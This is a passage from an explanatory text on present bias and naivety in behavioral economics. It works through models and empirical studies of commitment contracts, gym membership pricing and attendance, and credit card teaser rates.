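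A sophisticated agent may even choose an option that is worse in every respect than another available to her. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the agent must act on one of three dates, and rewards come at once while costs come later. Date 1 brings no reward and a cost of 1, date 2 a reward of 5 and a cost of 8, and date 3 a reward of 1 and no cost. With β = ½, she would act on date 2 if she waited until then, because 5 − ½ × 8 = 1 is more than the ½ she would assign to waiting for date 3. The sophisticated agent foresees this and acts on date 1 to avoid the larger loss, although date 3 has both a higher reward and a lower cost. The naive agent does worse still, since she plans to wait for date 3 but acts on date 2 and loses 3. Naive agents therefore don't always do better than sophisticated ones when rewards are immediate.

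Foresight protects an agent from losses that depend on her being wrong about what she will do, such as those from the monopolist's two offers and the repeated postponement of the report. It doesn't give her control over what she will do, so it can't protect her when the later choice is itself the problem, as with the coupon or the dealer who charges $1 to stay away. In those cases, O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest, knowing about a future lapse helps if it makes a lapse today look worse, and hurts if it makes one look less harmful. A smoker who knows that she will keep putting off quitting has a reason to quit now. Someone who is sure that she will end up addicted may decide she might as well start. They think this knowledge probably helps more often than it hurts, but say that no general principle guarantees it.

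### Why a sophisticated agent might refuse a commitment contract

On the first Saturday, the sophisticated agent with the coupon values the Depp film at 6.5 and the film she is about to see at 3, so she would give up as much as 3.5 for a contract that made her wait. A naive agent sees no need for one because she wrongly expects to wait anyway, and an agent without present bias needs none because she will wait. Economists have therefore treated demand for commitment contracts as evidence that people have a present bias and know it.

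A sophisticated agent can sometimes commit herself without a contract. Suppose there are three films, worth 6, 11 and 21, and she can see only one a week. With one coupon, she sees the first film. With two coupons, both of which she must use, she skips the first film, because skipping it forces her to see the other two. A naive agent with two coupons sees the first film, planning to save the other coupon for the third, but then uses it on the second.

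*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies that offered people commitment contracts with no financial upside. On average, 37% of people accepted contracts with penalties and 45% accepted contracts that removed options. Average acceptance of the penalty contracts was 22% when people staked their own money and 47% when the experimenters supplied it.

These rates are higher than the theory predicts, because a commitment contract is costly whenever circumstances change. Suppose the gym customer whose workout costs 10 and brings 12 units of health later, with β = 0.7, is sophisticated. On Sunday she can agree to a penalty, payable later, if she misses Tuesday's workout. The penalty must be about 2.3 to get her to the gym, so that 0.7 × (12 + 2.3) covers the cost of 10. If nothing can go wrong, she goes, never pays, and gains 2 by the long-run standard. But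 if she wakes up ill on Tuesday and a workout would cost her 20, she sensibly stays at home and pays the penalty. The contract is therefore worth signing only if the chance of illness is below about 47%. With β = 0.6, the penalty would have to be about 4.7, and the contract would be worth signing only if the chance of illness were below 30%.

So a customer who knows she has a stronger bias can have less reason to sign. Carrera and colleagues prove this for a broad class of uncertain costs, extending numerical examples by Laibson. In one of their cases, the cost of going is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If it exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants a commitment contract. Someone who turns down a contract may therefore be fully aware of her bias.

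People's responses to an extra chance to act can also reveal their type. The economist David Freeman shows that an extra opportunity can lead a naive person to finish a task later, and a sophisticated person to finish it earlier, even if neither uses it. In the cinema example, if the third Saturday were unavailable for writing the report, the naive agent would write it on the second, since 5 is less than 6.5. When the third Saturday is available, she delays until the fourth. In the coupon case, if the great film weren't showing on the third Saturday, the sophisticated agent would wait for the Depp film. When it is showing, she settles for the mediocre one.

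### Comparing forecasts with behaviour

A more direct way to measure naivety is to ask people what they will do and then compare their predictions with what they do. Carrera and colleagues distinguish how people want to behave, how they expect to behave and how they actually behave. These are the same for a consistent person but all different for a partly naive one.

Augenblick and Rabin measured all three in a laboratory experiment in which college students did unpleasant tasks. Carrera and colleagues report the experiment's estimates as a β of 0.85 and a β̂ of 1, so on average the students had a moderate present bias but expected to have none.

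A gym is harder to study than a laboratory because nobody knows in advance how much effort a visit will take on a given day. Carrera and colleagues extended a method from Acland and Levy's research on gym attendance to estimate both β and β̂. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern US city, most of them students or employed people in their twenties and thirties. The members forecast how often they would visit over the next four weeks, first with no payment and then with payments of $1 to $12 per visit. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them either a payment or no payment and counted their visits.

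With no payment, the members forecast 11.5 visits on average and made 7.2. With $7 a visit, they forecast 17.7 and made 13.3. The researchers didn't reward accurate forecasts, because a member who knew about her bias could have used such a reward as a commitment contract, forecasting more visits than she expected to give herself a reason to make them.

The gap between forecasts and visits suggests that β̂ is higher than β, but doesn't show their values. To estimate them, the researchers also asked members how much each payment scheme was worth to them. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8, if she cares only about the money. If she would pay more than $8, she must also value the extra visits the scheme will prompt, which means she expects to go less often than she would like. The members valued the $1 scheme at $18.30, though they expected to earn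 only about $13 from it. Part of the difference may have arisen because members generally liked being offered an incentive, so the researchers prefer an estimate that leaves out the first dollar. It implies that members would pay about $1.78 to make themselves go one more time.

To turn these answers into a β and a β̂, the researchers assume that the effort cost of a visit varies from day to day according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. A member goes on any day when that cost is below β(b + p), where b is the later health benefit and p is the payment. Expected visits over 28 days are then

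28 × (1 − e^(−λβ(b + p)))

and her forecast follows the same formula, with β̂ in place of β. The best fit has β = 0.55, β̂ = 0.84, b = $9.66 and 1/λ = $14.81. With no payment, these values give 8.4 visits and a forecast of 11.8, so the model overstates how often people actually went. With $7 a visit, they give 12.9 visits and a forecast of 17.1, which is closer.

These estimates imply that the average member recognised 36% of her bias, measured as (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). In the cinema examples, someone with her β and β̂ would write the report on the last Saturday.

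People could also overestimate their visits for reasons unrelated to present bias, such as reporting what they hope to do or forgetting how busy they will be. The researchers have some evidence against this. They showed some members a graph of their past visits, asked them to estimate their weekly average from it, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated by about a visit a week. These members forecast fewer visits and were willing to pay more to change their behaviour. Their estimated β̂ was 0.78, compared with 0.86 for members who received no information, while β was 0.54 in both groups. If members had only been reporting their hopes, it is hard to see why correcting their forecasts would have made them willing to pay more. In an earlier round, the graph alone had no noticeable effect on forecasts.

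### Contracts for more visits and for fewer

The same members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so members had no financial reason to take it. They could also choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 12 times. Most members faced the same choices with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

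| Threshold | Took the contract for more visits | Took the contract for fewer visits | Of those who took "more", also took "fewer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Someone might want to commit to going at least 12 times, or perhaps to going fewer times than that, but it makes no sense to want both. Yet nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer, and they were more likely to take the contract for fewer visits than members in general.

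Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people find such contracts hard to evaluate, or tend to accept offers. Even if errors are equally likely in either direction, they inflate demand for anything few people want. If 5% of people want a contract and 10% choose the wrong option, about 14% will take it. The people most prone to error will also be the most likely to take both contracts, which would explain why people who take one tend to take the other.

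The members don't seem to have misread the question. Those who expected to go often thought they would probably meet the "more" contract and probably miss the "fewer" one, even among those who took both. Demand for the "fewer" contracts fell only from 31% to 30% when the sample excluded people who failed an attention or comprehension check or turned down free money. The takers also weren't just people who would have met the condition anyway, since members who expected to exceed a "fewer" threshold by two or even four visits were nearly as likely to take that contract as everyone else.

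Demand for commitment is hard to read as a sign of sophistication. Information about past visits, which made members more aware of their bias, reduced demand for the "more" contracts by about 8 percentage points. The more members overestimated their visits, the more likely they were to sign. Those who took the 12-visit contract had an estimated β of 0.50 and β̂ of 0.81, similar to the figures for all members. Members who took "more" and refused "fewer" were no more willing than others to pay to change their behaviour, so counting only them does not identify the sophisticated members either.

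This may not apply to every commitment contract. The $80 came from the experimenters, and people may think harder when they stake their own money. They may also learn from experience. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan studied data-entry workers and found that demand for commitment was associated with signs of inconsistency only after the workers had repeated experience with the contracts. But a researcher who offers a contract once and counts the acceptances doesn't know how many of them are mistakes. Of the 33 studies, only 17 mention any explanation of this kind, and 8 discuss one in depth.

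Among members who had wanted the 12-visit contract, being assigned it raised attendance by about 3.5 visits, though 35% of those who took it missed the target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, by the long-run standard, taking the contract left a member $18.69 worse off on average. If we count only the health benefits and the effort of the visits, and ignore who ends up with the money, offering the contract produced a gain of $1.21 for each member in the study. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have increased attendance by the same amount and produced a gain of $4.39.

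A firm could therefore make money by selling such contracts. The forfeited payments average about $10 per member offered a contract, and a firm that kept them would profit from customers who had signed up to control their own behavior.

### How large is human present bias?

Carrera and colleagues compare their estimates with five others that cover both β and β̂. The last column is the share of the bias that people recognise, calculated from β and β̂.

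| Setting | β | β̂ | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | 0.31 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Care for high blood pressure in India | 0.37 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Giving up smoking | 0.67 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Payday loans | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Unpleasant laboratory tasks | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0% |

In all six, people underestimate their bias, but by such different amounts that an average would mean little. The studies differ in who took part, what they were deciding about and how the researchers estimated β, so the table can't show which of these differences matters. Publication bias may also have pushed the published figures down, since a β close to 1 is a less striking result, and none of these figures is corrected for that. A larger body of laboratory research, part of which Imai and colleagues pooled in a 2020 meta-analysis, deals almost entirely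 with β, so it gives little idea of how many people would be surprised by their own later choices.

None of the six estimates comes from choices between sooner and later sums of money, the method experimenters use most often. Those choices are a doubtful guide to present bias because people can save and borrow. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, point out that someone offered less than the bank's interest rate for waiting should take the cash and deposit it, however patient she is. People may also choose the earlier sum because they expect inflation or don't trust the experimenter to pay later. These problems don't apply in the same way to effort, which people can't save or borrow as they can money. This may help explain the contrast between effort and money that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found.

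Not paying participants avoids the problem of trust, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested whether it changes their answers. They asked 119 people in a laboratory in Spain and 721 people in rural Nigeria to make 20 choices each between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. They randomly assigned people to real payment, a one-in-ten chance of it, or no payment. Hypothetical choices mostly matched the paid ones for both short and long delays. The Spanish groups had only about 40 people each, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference, but the Nigerian groups had about 240.

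The one-in-ten chance of payment did change people's choices, so this common way of saving money on experiments may be worse than paying nobody. In an online study of 637 people, those who had played other games first made more patient choices, especially over short delays, whether or not the games involved real money.

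## Gym contracts

The gym members whom Carrera and colleagues studied went much less often than they expected to. A gym that knows its customers overestimate their attendance can profit without selling them penalties. It can charge a high membership fee and little or nothing per visit, so that people pay for the visits they expect to make.

Many gyms do price this way. DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) surveyed the 97 health clubs in the Boston area. Of these, 87 offered a monthly contract and 90 an annual one, with a joining fee and no charge per visit, and 82 also let people pay by the visit. But free visits would also suit a customer who knows she has trouble making herself go and wants help with it. DellaVigna and Malmendier's earlier paper, *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), worked out which contract earns a gym the most from each kind of customer.

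### Deriving the price of a visit

Suppose a gym charges a membership fee L and a price p per visit, and each visit costs the gym k. For simplicity, we consider one day on which the customer could go, and set δ = 1. A visit takes effort e, which she learns only on the day, and brings health benefits worth b later. F(x) is the probability that e is at most x, and f is the corresponding density.

On the day, the benefit is worth only βb to her, so she goes if e ≤ βb − p. When she signs up, she expects to go if e ≤ β̂b − p. The gym bills her after the day she signs, so at that point the fee, the effort and the benefit all lie in the future, β cancels out, and she judges the contract by her long-run preferences. The highest fee she will accept is her expected gain from the visits she thinks she will make:

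L = ∫ (b − p − e) f(e) de, with e running from 0 to β̂b − p

The gym receives this fee, plus p − k for each visit she really makes, so its expected profit is

L + (p − k) × F(βb − p)

Now suppose the gym cuts p by a small amount. She will accept a higher fee, partly because every visit she expects to make is now cheaper. She also expects to make a few more visits. Each of these is worth (1 − β̂)b to her when she signs, because her later self only just bothers to go, while her present self would like her to. Against this, the gym collects less on each visit she actually makes, and it has to provide some extra visits. At the most profitable price these effects balance, which gives

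k − p = (1 − β̂)b × f(β̂b − p) / f(βb − p) + [F(β̂b − p) − F(βb − p)] / f(βb − p)

The left side is the discount, the amount by which the price of a visit falls below its cost. The first term on the right reflects the value of commitment. A customer who expects to skip visits she would like to make will pay more up front for a contract that makes each visit cheaper. This term is zero for a naive agent, who thinks she doesn't need this help.

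The second term arises when the customer overestimates her attendance. If the gym cuts the price per visit by a dollar, it can raise the fee by a dollar for each visit she expects to make, but it loses a dollar only for each visit she actually makes. This term is zero for a sophisticated customer, who predicts her attendance correctly. If the customer has no present bias, both terms are zero and the gym charges what a visit costs it to provide.

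### Why the price alone reveals so little

Suppose effort is equally likely to be anything between 0 and some maximum, so that f is constant over that range. As long as both of the customer's cut-offs fall in the range, the commitment part is (1 − β̂)b and the overestimation part is (β̂ − β)b. Their sum is (1 − β)b, which doesn't depend on β̂, so a naive customer and a sophisticated one with the same β get the same price per visit.

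For example, suppose a visit is worth $20 later, the effort it takes is as bad as losing anything from $0 to $20, and β is 0.7. The discount is then 0.3 × $20 = $6 for everyone. If a visit costs the gym $6 to provide, the gym will make visits free.

| | Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.7) | Partly naive (β̂ = 0.8) | Naive (β̂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment part of the discount | $6 | $4 | $0 |
| Overestimation part of the discount | $0 | $2 | $6 |
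| Chance she expects of going | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Actual chance of going | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Highest fee she accepts | $9.10 | $9.60 | $10.00 |
| Value of membership by her sign-up preferences | $9.10 | $9.10 | $9.10 |

The naive customer expects to go however much effort it takes. The effort averages $10, so she expects to gain 20 − 10 = $10 and will pay that much. But she goes only when the effort is below $14, which happens 70% of the time. The effort then averages $7, so membership is worth 0.7 × (20 − 7) = $9.10. She therefore overpays by 90 cents for each day she could have gone. The sophisticated customer makes the same visits but pays $9.10, so she breaks even. Either customer costs the gym an average of $4.20, so it makes $4.90 from the sophisticated one and $5.80 from the naive one.

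The free visits do no harm. Both customers go whenever the effort is below $14, which is when the health benefit exceeds the effort and the gym's cost combined. If the gym charged $6 a visit, they would go only 40% of the time and miss many worthwhile workouts. The naive customer loses because her fee includes payment for visits she won't make.

An observer who knows only that the gym charges a fee and lets members in free therefore can't tell whether it is exploiting them. The exact match depends on uniformly distributed effort costs, but other distributions can come close. With the exponential effort costs and the other values from Carrera and colleagues, the formula gives a discount of $4.35 for a sophisticated member and $3.77 for a fully naive one. For their average member it is $3.83, and about two thirds of that comes from overestimation. An observer would have to know the gym's costs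 almost to the cent to infer naivety from differences this small. If an extra visit cost the gym almost nothing, it would charge almost nothing for that visit even if none of its customers had present bias.

To detect exploitation, then, one needs to know how often members go and what they could have paid instead.

### What members of three clubs paid

DellaVigna and Malmendier obtained billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three clubs in New England, covering about three years from April 1997. At the two larger clubs, someone without a subsidy could choose between three arrangements:

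- A monthly contract at $70 to $85, which renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or by letter.
- An annual contract at ten times the monthly fee, which lapsed after a year unless the member signed up again.
- Payment by the visit, at $12 a time or $100 for a pass good for ten visits.

The third club had a similar menu at lower prices. Of all the members, 89% started on a monthly contract.

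Many members had employers who paid part of the fee, so the researchers based their main comparison on the 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 themselves. Over their first six months, these members paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. They could have paid $10 a visit with the ten-visit pass, and about 80% would have saved money by using passes for the same visits. The median member paid $21.89 a visit, and a tenth of the members paid more than $120. Among all 6,875 members who started on monthly contracts, including those with subsidies, the average was only $10.35 a visit, so the $17.27 average describes people who paid the full price.

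The attendance records probably did not miss enough visits to explain this. Each member handed her card to an employee, who swiped it while she exercised, so employees did not wave people through to shorten a queue. The clubs also reported attendance to the employers who subsidised it, which gave the clubs a reason to count every visit, and perhaps to overcount.

To measure the total cost, the researchers followed unsubsidised members who had joined before October 1997. Those who started on a monthly contract spent an average of $1,423 before they left or the records ended. The same visits would have cost them $614 less with ten-visit passes, even counting coupons left unused on the last pass. Members who started on an annual contract spent an average of $1 less than they would have with passes.

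Annual members broke even, although they too went only 4.36 times a month in their first year and paid $15.22 a visit. This was because their contract lapsed at the end of the year, and many of the people who rarely went did not sign up again. Those who stayed averaged 5.98 visits a month in the second year. Among monthly members, attendance fell to 3.63 visits a month in the second half of the first year, and it stayed below its starting level among those who remained after that.

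Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, during which she paid $187. For a fifth of members, the gap was at least four months. After fourteen months, people who had started on a monthly contract were about 17% more likely to still be members than people who had started on an annual one, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. By the 27th month, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

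The result at fourteen months is the opposite of what we would expect from well-informed customers. Over a year, a monthly member pays twelve monthly fees while an annual member pays the equivalent of ten, and the extra money buys the freedom to leave. Annual members were also keener at the start, making 10% more visits in their second to fourth months, so they had more reason to stay.

### Other reasons to pay $17 for a $10 visit

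Present bias with naivety would explain all this, but so might several simpler things, such as the trouble of paying by the visit or of cancelling. Both were easy at these clubs. A customer who wanted a ten-visit pass filled in a short form and then came in exactly as members did. If she chose membership just to avoid the form, she would have to be willing to pay more than $70 to save a few minutes. DellaVigna and Malmendier put the cost of cancelling by letter or at the desk at less than $15. They calculate that a customer without present bias would put off cancelling for no more than ten days on average if it saved her $1 a day.

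Risk aversion is an implausible explanation for choosing the flat fee, even though the fee makes the monthly bill predictable. At 4.36 visits a month, the pass would have cost the average member about $44, so she was paying an extra $32 a month to avoid small variations in her bill. Anyone that averse to risk over a few tens of dollars would have to be implausibly timid about larger sums. Risk aversion also doesn't explain why a member would keep paying after she has stopped going.

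A liking for flat rates in themselves is harder to dismiss. Some people dislike feeling that each workout costs them money, and will pay to avoid it even if they know how often they will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier tested this by asking 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall to imagine going five times a month and to choose between a monthly contract at $70 and ten-visit passes at $100. The contract would cost $20 a month more, but 18 still chose it. The question was hypothetical and the sample was small, but the result suggests that a substantial minority would overpay even with accurate expectations. The other 30 preferred the passes. At the clubs, nearly nine in ten flat-rate members had chosen a monthly contract, and four fifths of the unsubsidised monthly members lost money on it, although the data exclude people who paid by the visit.

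The same people forecast that they would go an average of 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the 4.17 visits that members of the three clubs made. Someone who expects to go 9.5 times would expect to pay about $95 with passes, so she may choose a monthly contract because it looks cheaper, even if she has no particular preference for flat rates. However, the forecasts and the visits came from different people, on opposite coasts, which weakens the comparison.

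Some members may have understood their present bias and paid extra for free visits as a form of commitment, like the sophisticated customer in the model. Carrera and colleagues estimated that such commitment was worth $1.78 per extra visit. At that rate, it would justify paying only about $8 a month extra, even for members who would never have gone without free entry. This is a quarter of what the members in New England overpaid, though the comparison is rough because the estimate comes from a different gym more than a decade later. DellaVigna and Malmendier rely more on the late cancellations. By their calculations, a sophisticated member who could save $1 a day by leaving would take about five days to cancel if β = 0.8, and less than fifteen if β = 0.5.

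A naive member with β = 0.7 would take more than 60 days to cancel, because each day she expects to do it tomorrow, as the naive agent did with her report. In the same calculation, about a fifth of naive members delay for more than four months, which also matches the records. The match depends on the effort of cancelling being much the same from day to day. If it varied a lot, a naive member would soon reach an easy day and cancel then.

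Forgetting could explain the late cancellations without any present bias. It would also explain why annual members left sooner, since their contracts ended whether or not they remembered to cancel. It doesn't explain why people chose the monthly contract or why they forecast too many visits. A customer who knew she was forgetful would be wary of a contract she had to remember to cancel.

Sales staff may also have steered customers toward flat-rate contracts. A club earns more from a member who goes once a week on a flat rate than from one who pays by the visit, so its employees have a reason to play down the passes. Some customers surely knew about the alternative, because their health insurer offered them a choice between 20% off a flat-rate contract and paying $6 a visit. The 1,566 of them who took monthly contracts paid an average of $10.31 a visit over the first six months. Ignorance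 of the alternative therefore can't be the whole explanation, though an employee could still have pressed them to sign. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that persuasion could explain most of their findings, but not the forecasts.

Members who had paid more per visit while they were still going also took longer to cancel after they stopped. The correlation is modest, at about 0.19, but it is further evidence that the overpayment and the delays have a single cause. A member's overconfidence could easily produce both. If risk aversion explained the overpayment and forgetting explained the delays, there would be no particular reason to expect a correlation.

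### Overconfidence about what?

A customer can overestimate how often she will visit the gym without misjudging her self-control. She may overestimate the benefits of exercise or how many free evenings she will have next month. People may also join when they are most enthusiastic and assume that the enthusiasm will last. DellaVigna and Malmendier argue that this kind of optimism doesn't by itself explain why monthly members stayed enrolled longer than annual ones. Customers would also have to overestimate how efficiently they would handle a simple errand like cancelling. They concede that if people are generally overconfident about their future efficiency, that would fit the findings as well as naivety about present bias does.

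Data from Montreal help to separate overoptimism about attendance from a taste for flat rates. In *Health club attendance, expectations and self-control*, Garon, Masse and Michaud (2015) followed new gym members who had stated, when they signed, how often they expected to go, so the study compares forecasts and visits for the same people. For 57% of them, the contract cost more than paying at the door for each visit, by a median of $346. Almost everyone would have saved money by going as often as they planned, so their choice of contract made sense given their forecasts. A taste for flat rates is therefore hardly needed to explain that choice. Members may still have had such a taste, since hardly anyone had to choose between a flat rate and a lower expected bill.

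The 2014 working paper by Garon, Masse and Michaud covers nearly 1,500 contracts signed at 14 clubs in September 2011, almost all for a year. A single visit cost $14.95 and the median contract $39.10 a month, so a member broke even at about 2.6 visits a month. Members expected to go 3 times a week on average but went 1.37 times. The working paper puts the share who overpaid at 47.5% and their median extra cost at $262, so the size of the loss seems to depend on how it is calculated. In both versions, overpayment was common, and the contracts would have been worth buying if members had gone as often as they expected.

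The clubs also asked new members whether they tended to postpone training and whether they found it hard to maintain their training frequency. Based on the difficulty members reported, Garon and colleagues classed about half of those who answered as having self-control problems. These members went about 20% less often than the others, yet they forecast nearly the same number of visits. The gap in attendance was small in the autumn but grew much larger after the New Year.

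Members who said they put off training did go less, but they made almost no allowance for this when predicting their own visits. This counts against the view that members had merely misjudged how busy they would be. They seem to have known about the problem in general without applying it to the year ahead, which is roughly what partial naivety means. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 749 members answered the questions on motivation, and some may have blamed weak motivation when they were really short of time.

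In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023) reanalysed the experiment by Carrera and colleagues, using a question that the earlier analysis had left out. Before making any forecasts, participants had estimated how many of the past 100 days they had been to the gym. Slightly over a third were right to within five percentage points, and 90% of the rest overestimated their visits. Those who overestimated their past visits the most also tended to overestimate their future visits the most, although they went about as often as everyone else.

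A member who wrongly expects next month to be quiet, but sees no problem with her self-control, will forecast too many visits. Someone who foresees her own laziness would pay more for an incentive than she expects to earn from it, but this member won't. Optimism about free time can therefore raise a forecast, but it can't change how much someone will pay for each additional visit she expects an incentive to produce.

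In the experiment, that amount did vary. Participants with more accurate memories would pay an average of $2.51 to make themselves go one more time, and those with more inflated memories only $0.98. Sial and colleagues estimate that the two groups had almost the same β, but that the first recognised about half of its present bias and the second about a quarter. When they assumed instead that the groups differed only in how far they misjudged the effort of going, the model could reproduce the difference in forecasts but not in willingness to pay. When they allowed for both kinds of error, the estimated misjudgment of effort was close to zero.

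To get that last result, they had to fix β at their earlier estimate, because attendance alone can't distinguish a strong present bias from high effort costs. All the estimates come from one university gym. Within those limits, they support naivety about self-control over simple optimism, and they suggest how naivety can persist despite years of contrary evidence. The average participant had been a member for nearly three years, but someone who remembers going more often than she did has little reason to revise her forecast. Poor memory isn't the only obstacle to learning, however, since the information provided in this experiment lowered forecasts by similar amounts for members with good and bad memories.

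### What kind of loss members suffer

The average monthly member in New England could have saved $614. This is an overpayment rather than a sure loss, because she did get her workouts and the same gym offered a cheaper way to pay for them.

The size of her long-run loss is less clear. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the $614 understates it, because a member who switched to passes could also change how often she went, and would do so only if it made her better off. That reasoning works for someone with no present bias. A present-biased member who had to pay $10 for each visit might skip workouts she had earlier wanted to do, so part of her overpayment may buy exercise she would otherwise have missed.

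Suppose the customer in the worked example can pay $10 at the door instead of joining. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would then go only when the effort was below $4. Paying at the door is therefore worth $1.60 to her on average, compared with $9.10 for a membership with free visits, so she will pay up to $7.50 to join. As a member she will go 70% of the time, which would cost $7 on average at the door price, so she may overpay by 50 cents without having made any mistake.

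The naive customer values paying at the door at $2.50 and membership at $10, so she too will pay up to $7.50 to join. Without the $10 alternative, the gym could charge her the full $10. She overrates both arrangements by 90 cents, so the errors cancel, and at a fee of $7.50 she is no worse off as a member than paying at the door. The errors wouldn't cancel exactly with other distributions of effort, but the example shows that neither an overpayment nor a wrong forecast proves a long-run loss.

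The payments after the last visit are easier to judge. Free entry produced no exercise during those 2.31 months, so the $187 can't have paid for useful commitment. It didn't buy much flexibility either, because DellaVigna and Malmendier counted only people who had paid no joining fee and could expect to come back later at little or no cost. Anyone could also visit without a contract for $12. The $187 was therefore a clear overpayment, though still not strictly a sure loss. Cancelling would have cost at most $15, so the average member was at least $172 worse off by her own long-run preferences.

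In Montreal, where no contract renewed automatically, only about 31% of members signed up for another year, and those who had most overestimated their attendance were the least likely to. Garon and colleagues calculate that the average overestimation lowered the renewal rate by about nine percentage points. They note that a gym in this position may do better in the long run by sending reminders and getting its members to exercise, since it otherwise has to keep replacing those who leave disappointed.

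## Teaser rates and consumer credit

A gym profits from overconfident customers by charging a high fee in advance and little per visit. For goods that are pleasant now and costly later, DellaVigna and Malmendier's model predicts the opposite, a price per use above cost. Credit cards often fit this pattern. They cost little or nothing to take out, and many begin with a teaser rate, a low introductory interest rate that later rises.

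Suppose a bank charges 4.9% interest for six months and 16% afterwards, and pays 6% for the money it lends. A customer who owes $2,500 and repays it after six months has paid $61 in interest, and the bank has lost about $14. If she still owes the $2,500 six months later, she has paid $261 over the year and the bank has made about $111. Ignoring defaults and postage, the bank profits as long as more than about one borrower in nine keeps the balance for the full year.

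A customer who is sure she will repay within six months doesn't care about the 16% rate that applies afterward, so the bank can attract her by lowering the 4.9% teaser rate instead. Without customers like her, these promotions are harder to explain. *The Conundrum of Zero APR* (Drozd and Kowalik, 2023) shows that in the basic theory of unsecured credit, lenders should price the expected risk of default period by period, and that this result depends on borrowers being time-consistent.

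A rival bank might offer 7.9% for a full year. If the customer repays after six months, the rival's card costs her $99, so the 4.9% card is cheaper. If she takes a year, the rival's card costs $198 and the 4.9% card costs $64 more. The two cost the same if she repays after a little over eight months, so her choice depends on when she expects to finish repaying.

### Six offers in the post

In 1995 a large American card issuer ran almost exactly this comparison. It mailed 600,000 people one of six offers, chosen at random, which differed only in the introductory rate and how long it lasted. The rate afterwards was always 16%. *Consumer Time Inconsistency* (Shui and Ausubel, 2004) analyses the results, and *Time Inconsistency in the Credit Card Market* (Shui, 2004) gives the details. The last column shows the average annual rate that borrowers paid over the two years after they took the card.

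| Introductory offer | Share who accepted | Average rate paid |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% for 6 months | 1.07% | 10.23% |
| 5.9% for 6 months | 0.90% | 11.35% |
| 6.9% for 6 months | 0.69% | 11.86% |
| 7.9% for 6 months | 0.65% | 12.35% |
| 6.9% for 9 months | 0.99% | 9.23% |
| 7.9% for 12 months | 0.94% | 8.32% |

When the offers lasted equally long, more people took the cheaper ones. But the 4.9% offer attracted more people than the twelve-month offer (1,073 against 944), even though those who took it went on to pay about two percentage points more in interest, or about $50 a year on a typical debt of $2,500. The difference in acceptances is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the smaller gap between the 4.9% and nine-month offers might be (p = 0.07).

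A few people with very large debts can distort an average, so Shui recalculated the interest for each customer who took the 4.9% offer under the twelve-month terms, assuming the same borrowing. The twelve-month terms would have saved 42% of them more than $10 and left 21% worse off. The 129 extra people who took the 4.9% offer are unlikely to have all been quick repayers, for whom it was the better deal. If customers had chosen that well, the twelve-month offer should have drawn in extra slow repayers, who seem to have been more common.

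A naive borrower would prefer the short offer because she underestimates how long she will stay in debt. Shui shows that a sophisticated borrower might prefer it too. In her three-period example, a borrower with β = 0.82 chooses between a card that charges 5% and then 20%, and one that charges 10% throughout. The naive borrower takes the first card because she expects to have savings by the second period, but then she borrows again. The sophisticated borrower takes it because she knows she will borrow less at 20%: about 1.3% of a period's income in the second period, compared with 3.5% on the 10% card. Both pay more interest than they would have paid on the other card for the same borrowing, so the overpayment doesn't show which of them is naive.

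Shui estimated β with a model in which borrowers have uncertain incomes, receive offers from other banks and find switching cards more trouble at some times than at others. The best-fitting β is 0.79 if borrowers are sophisticated and 0.82 if they are naive. With a bias this mild, the two types behave so similarly that the experiment's data can't be used to tell them apart.

A model without present bias fits less than half as well. It requires an average switching cost of about $860, compared with roughly $150 in the two models with present bias, and it still predicts that average debt falls from $3,500 to $900 over two years. Actual average debt fell only from $2,700 to $2,600. Shui also tested a model in which consistent borrowers were unusually impatient just on the day the offer arrived, which might have explained the appeal of the low rate, but the fit hardly improved.

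The data formally reject all three models behind these estimates, which is common with samples this large. The two present-biased models also predict that nearly everyone borrows at the start, but only about 65% of the cardholders did. The mismatch may arise because Shui assumes that everybody has the same β.

The other puzzle is why so few people moved their debt when the low rate ended. Households that qualified for new cards were getting at least three offers a month, typically at 5.9% for six months, and 96% of the cardholders were still creditworthy. Yet more than 35% were still borrowing at 16% after two years. Shui argues that people took the card when switching was unusually easy for them, and that such moments are rare.

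A much smaller obstacle might keep a naive borrower from switching. Moving $2,000 from 16% to 5.9% saves about 55 cents a day. If β = 0.8 and the form is equally unpleasant every day, she will keep putting it off if filling it in is worse than losing about $2.20, as naive gym members put off cancelling. Shui's model uses quarterly periods, which leave little room for this kind of delay. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka treat procrastination as a possible reason why people keep bad deals with card companies, energy suppliers and insurers.

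Some borrowers seem to restrain themselves. Cho and Rust (2013) studied a card company that offered interest-free instalments for up to twelve months to customers chosen more or less at random. Customers accepted only 20% of these offers, and Cho and Rust report widespread signs of precommitment among those who accepted.

### A cheap schedule that the borrower won't keep

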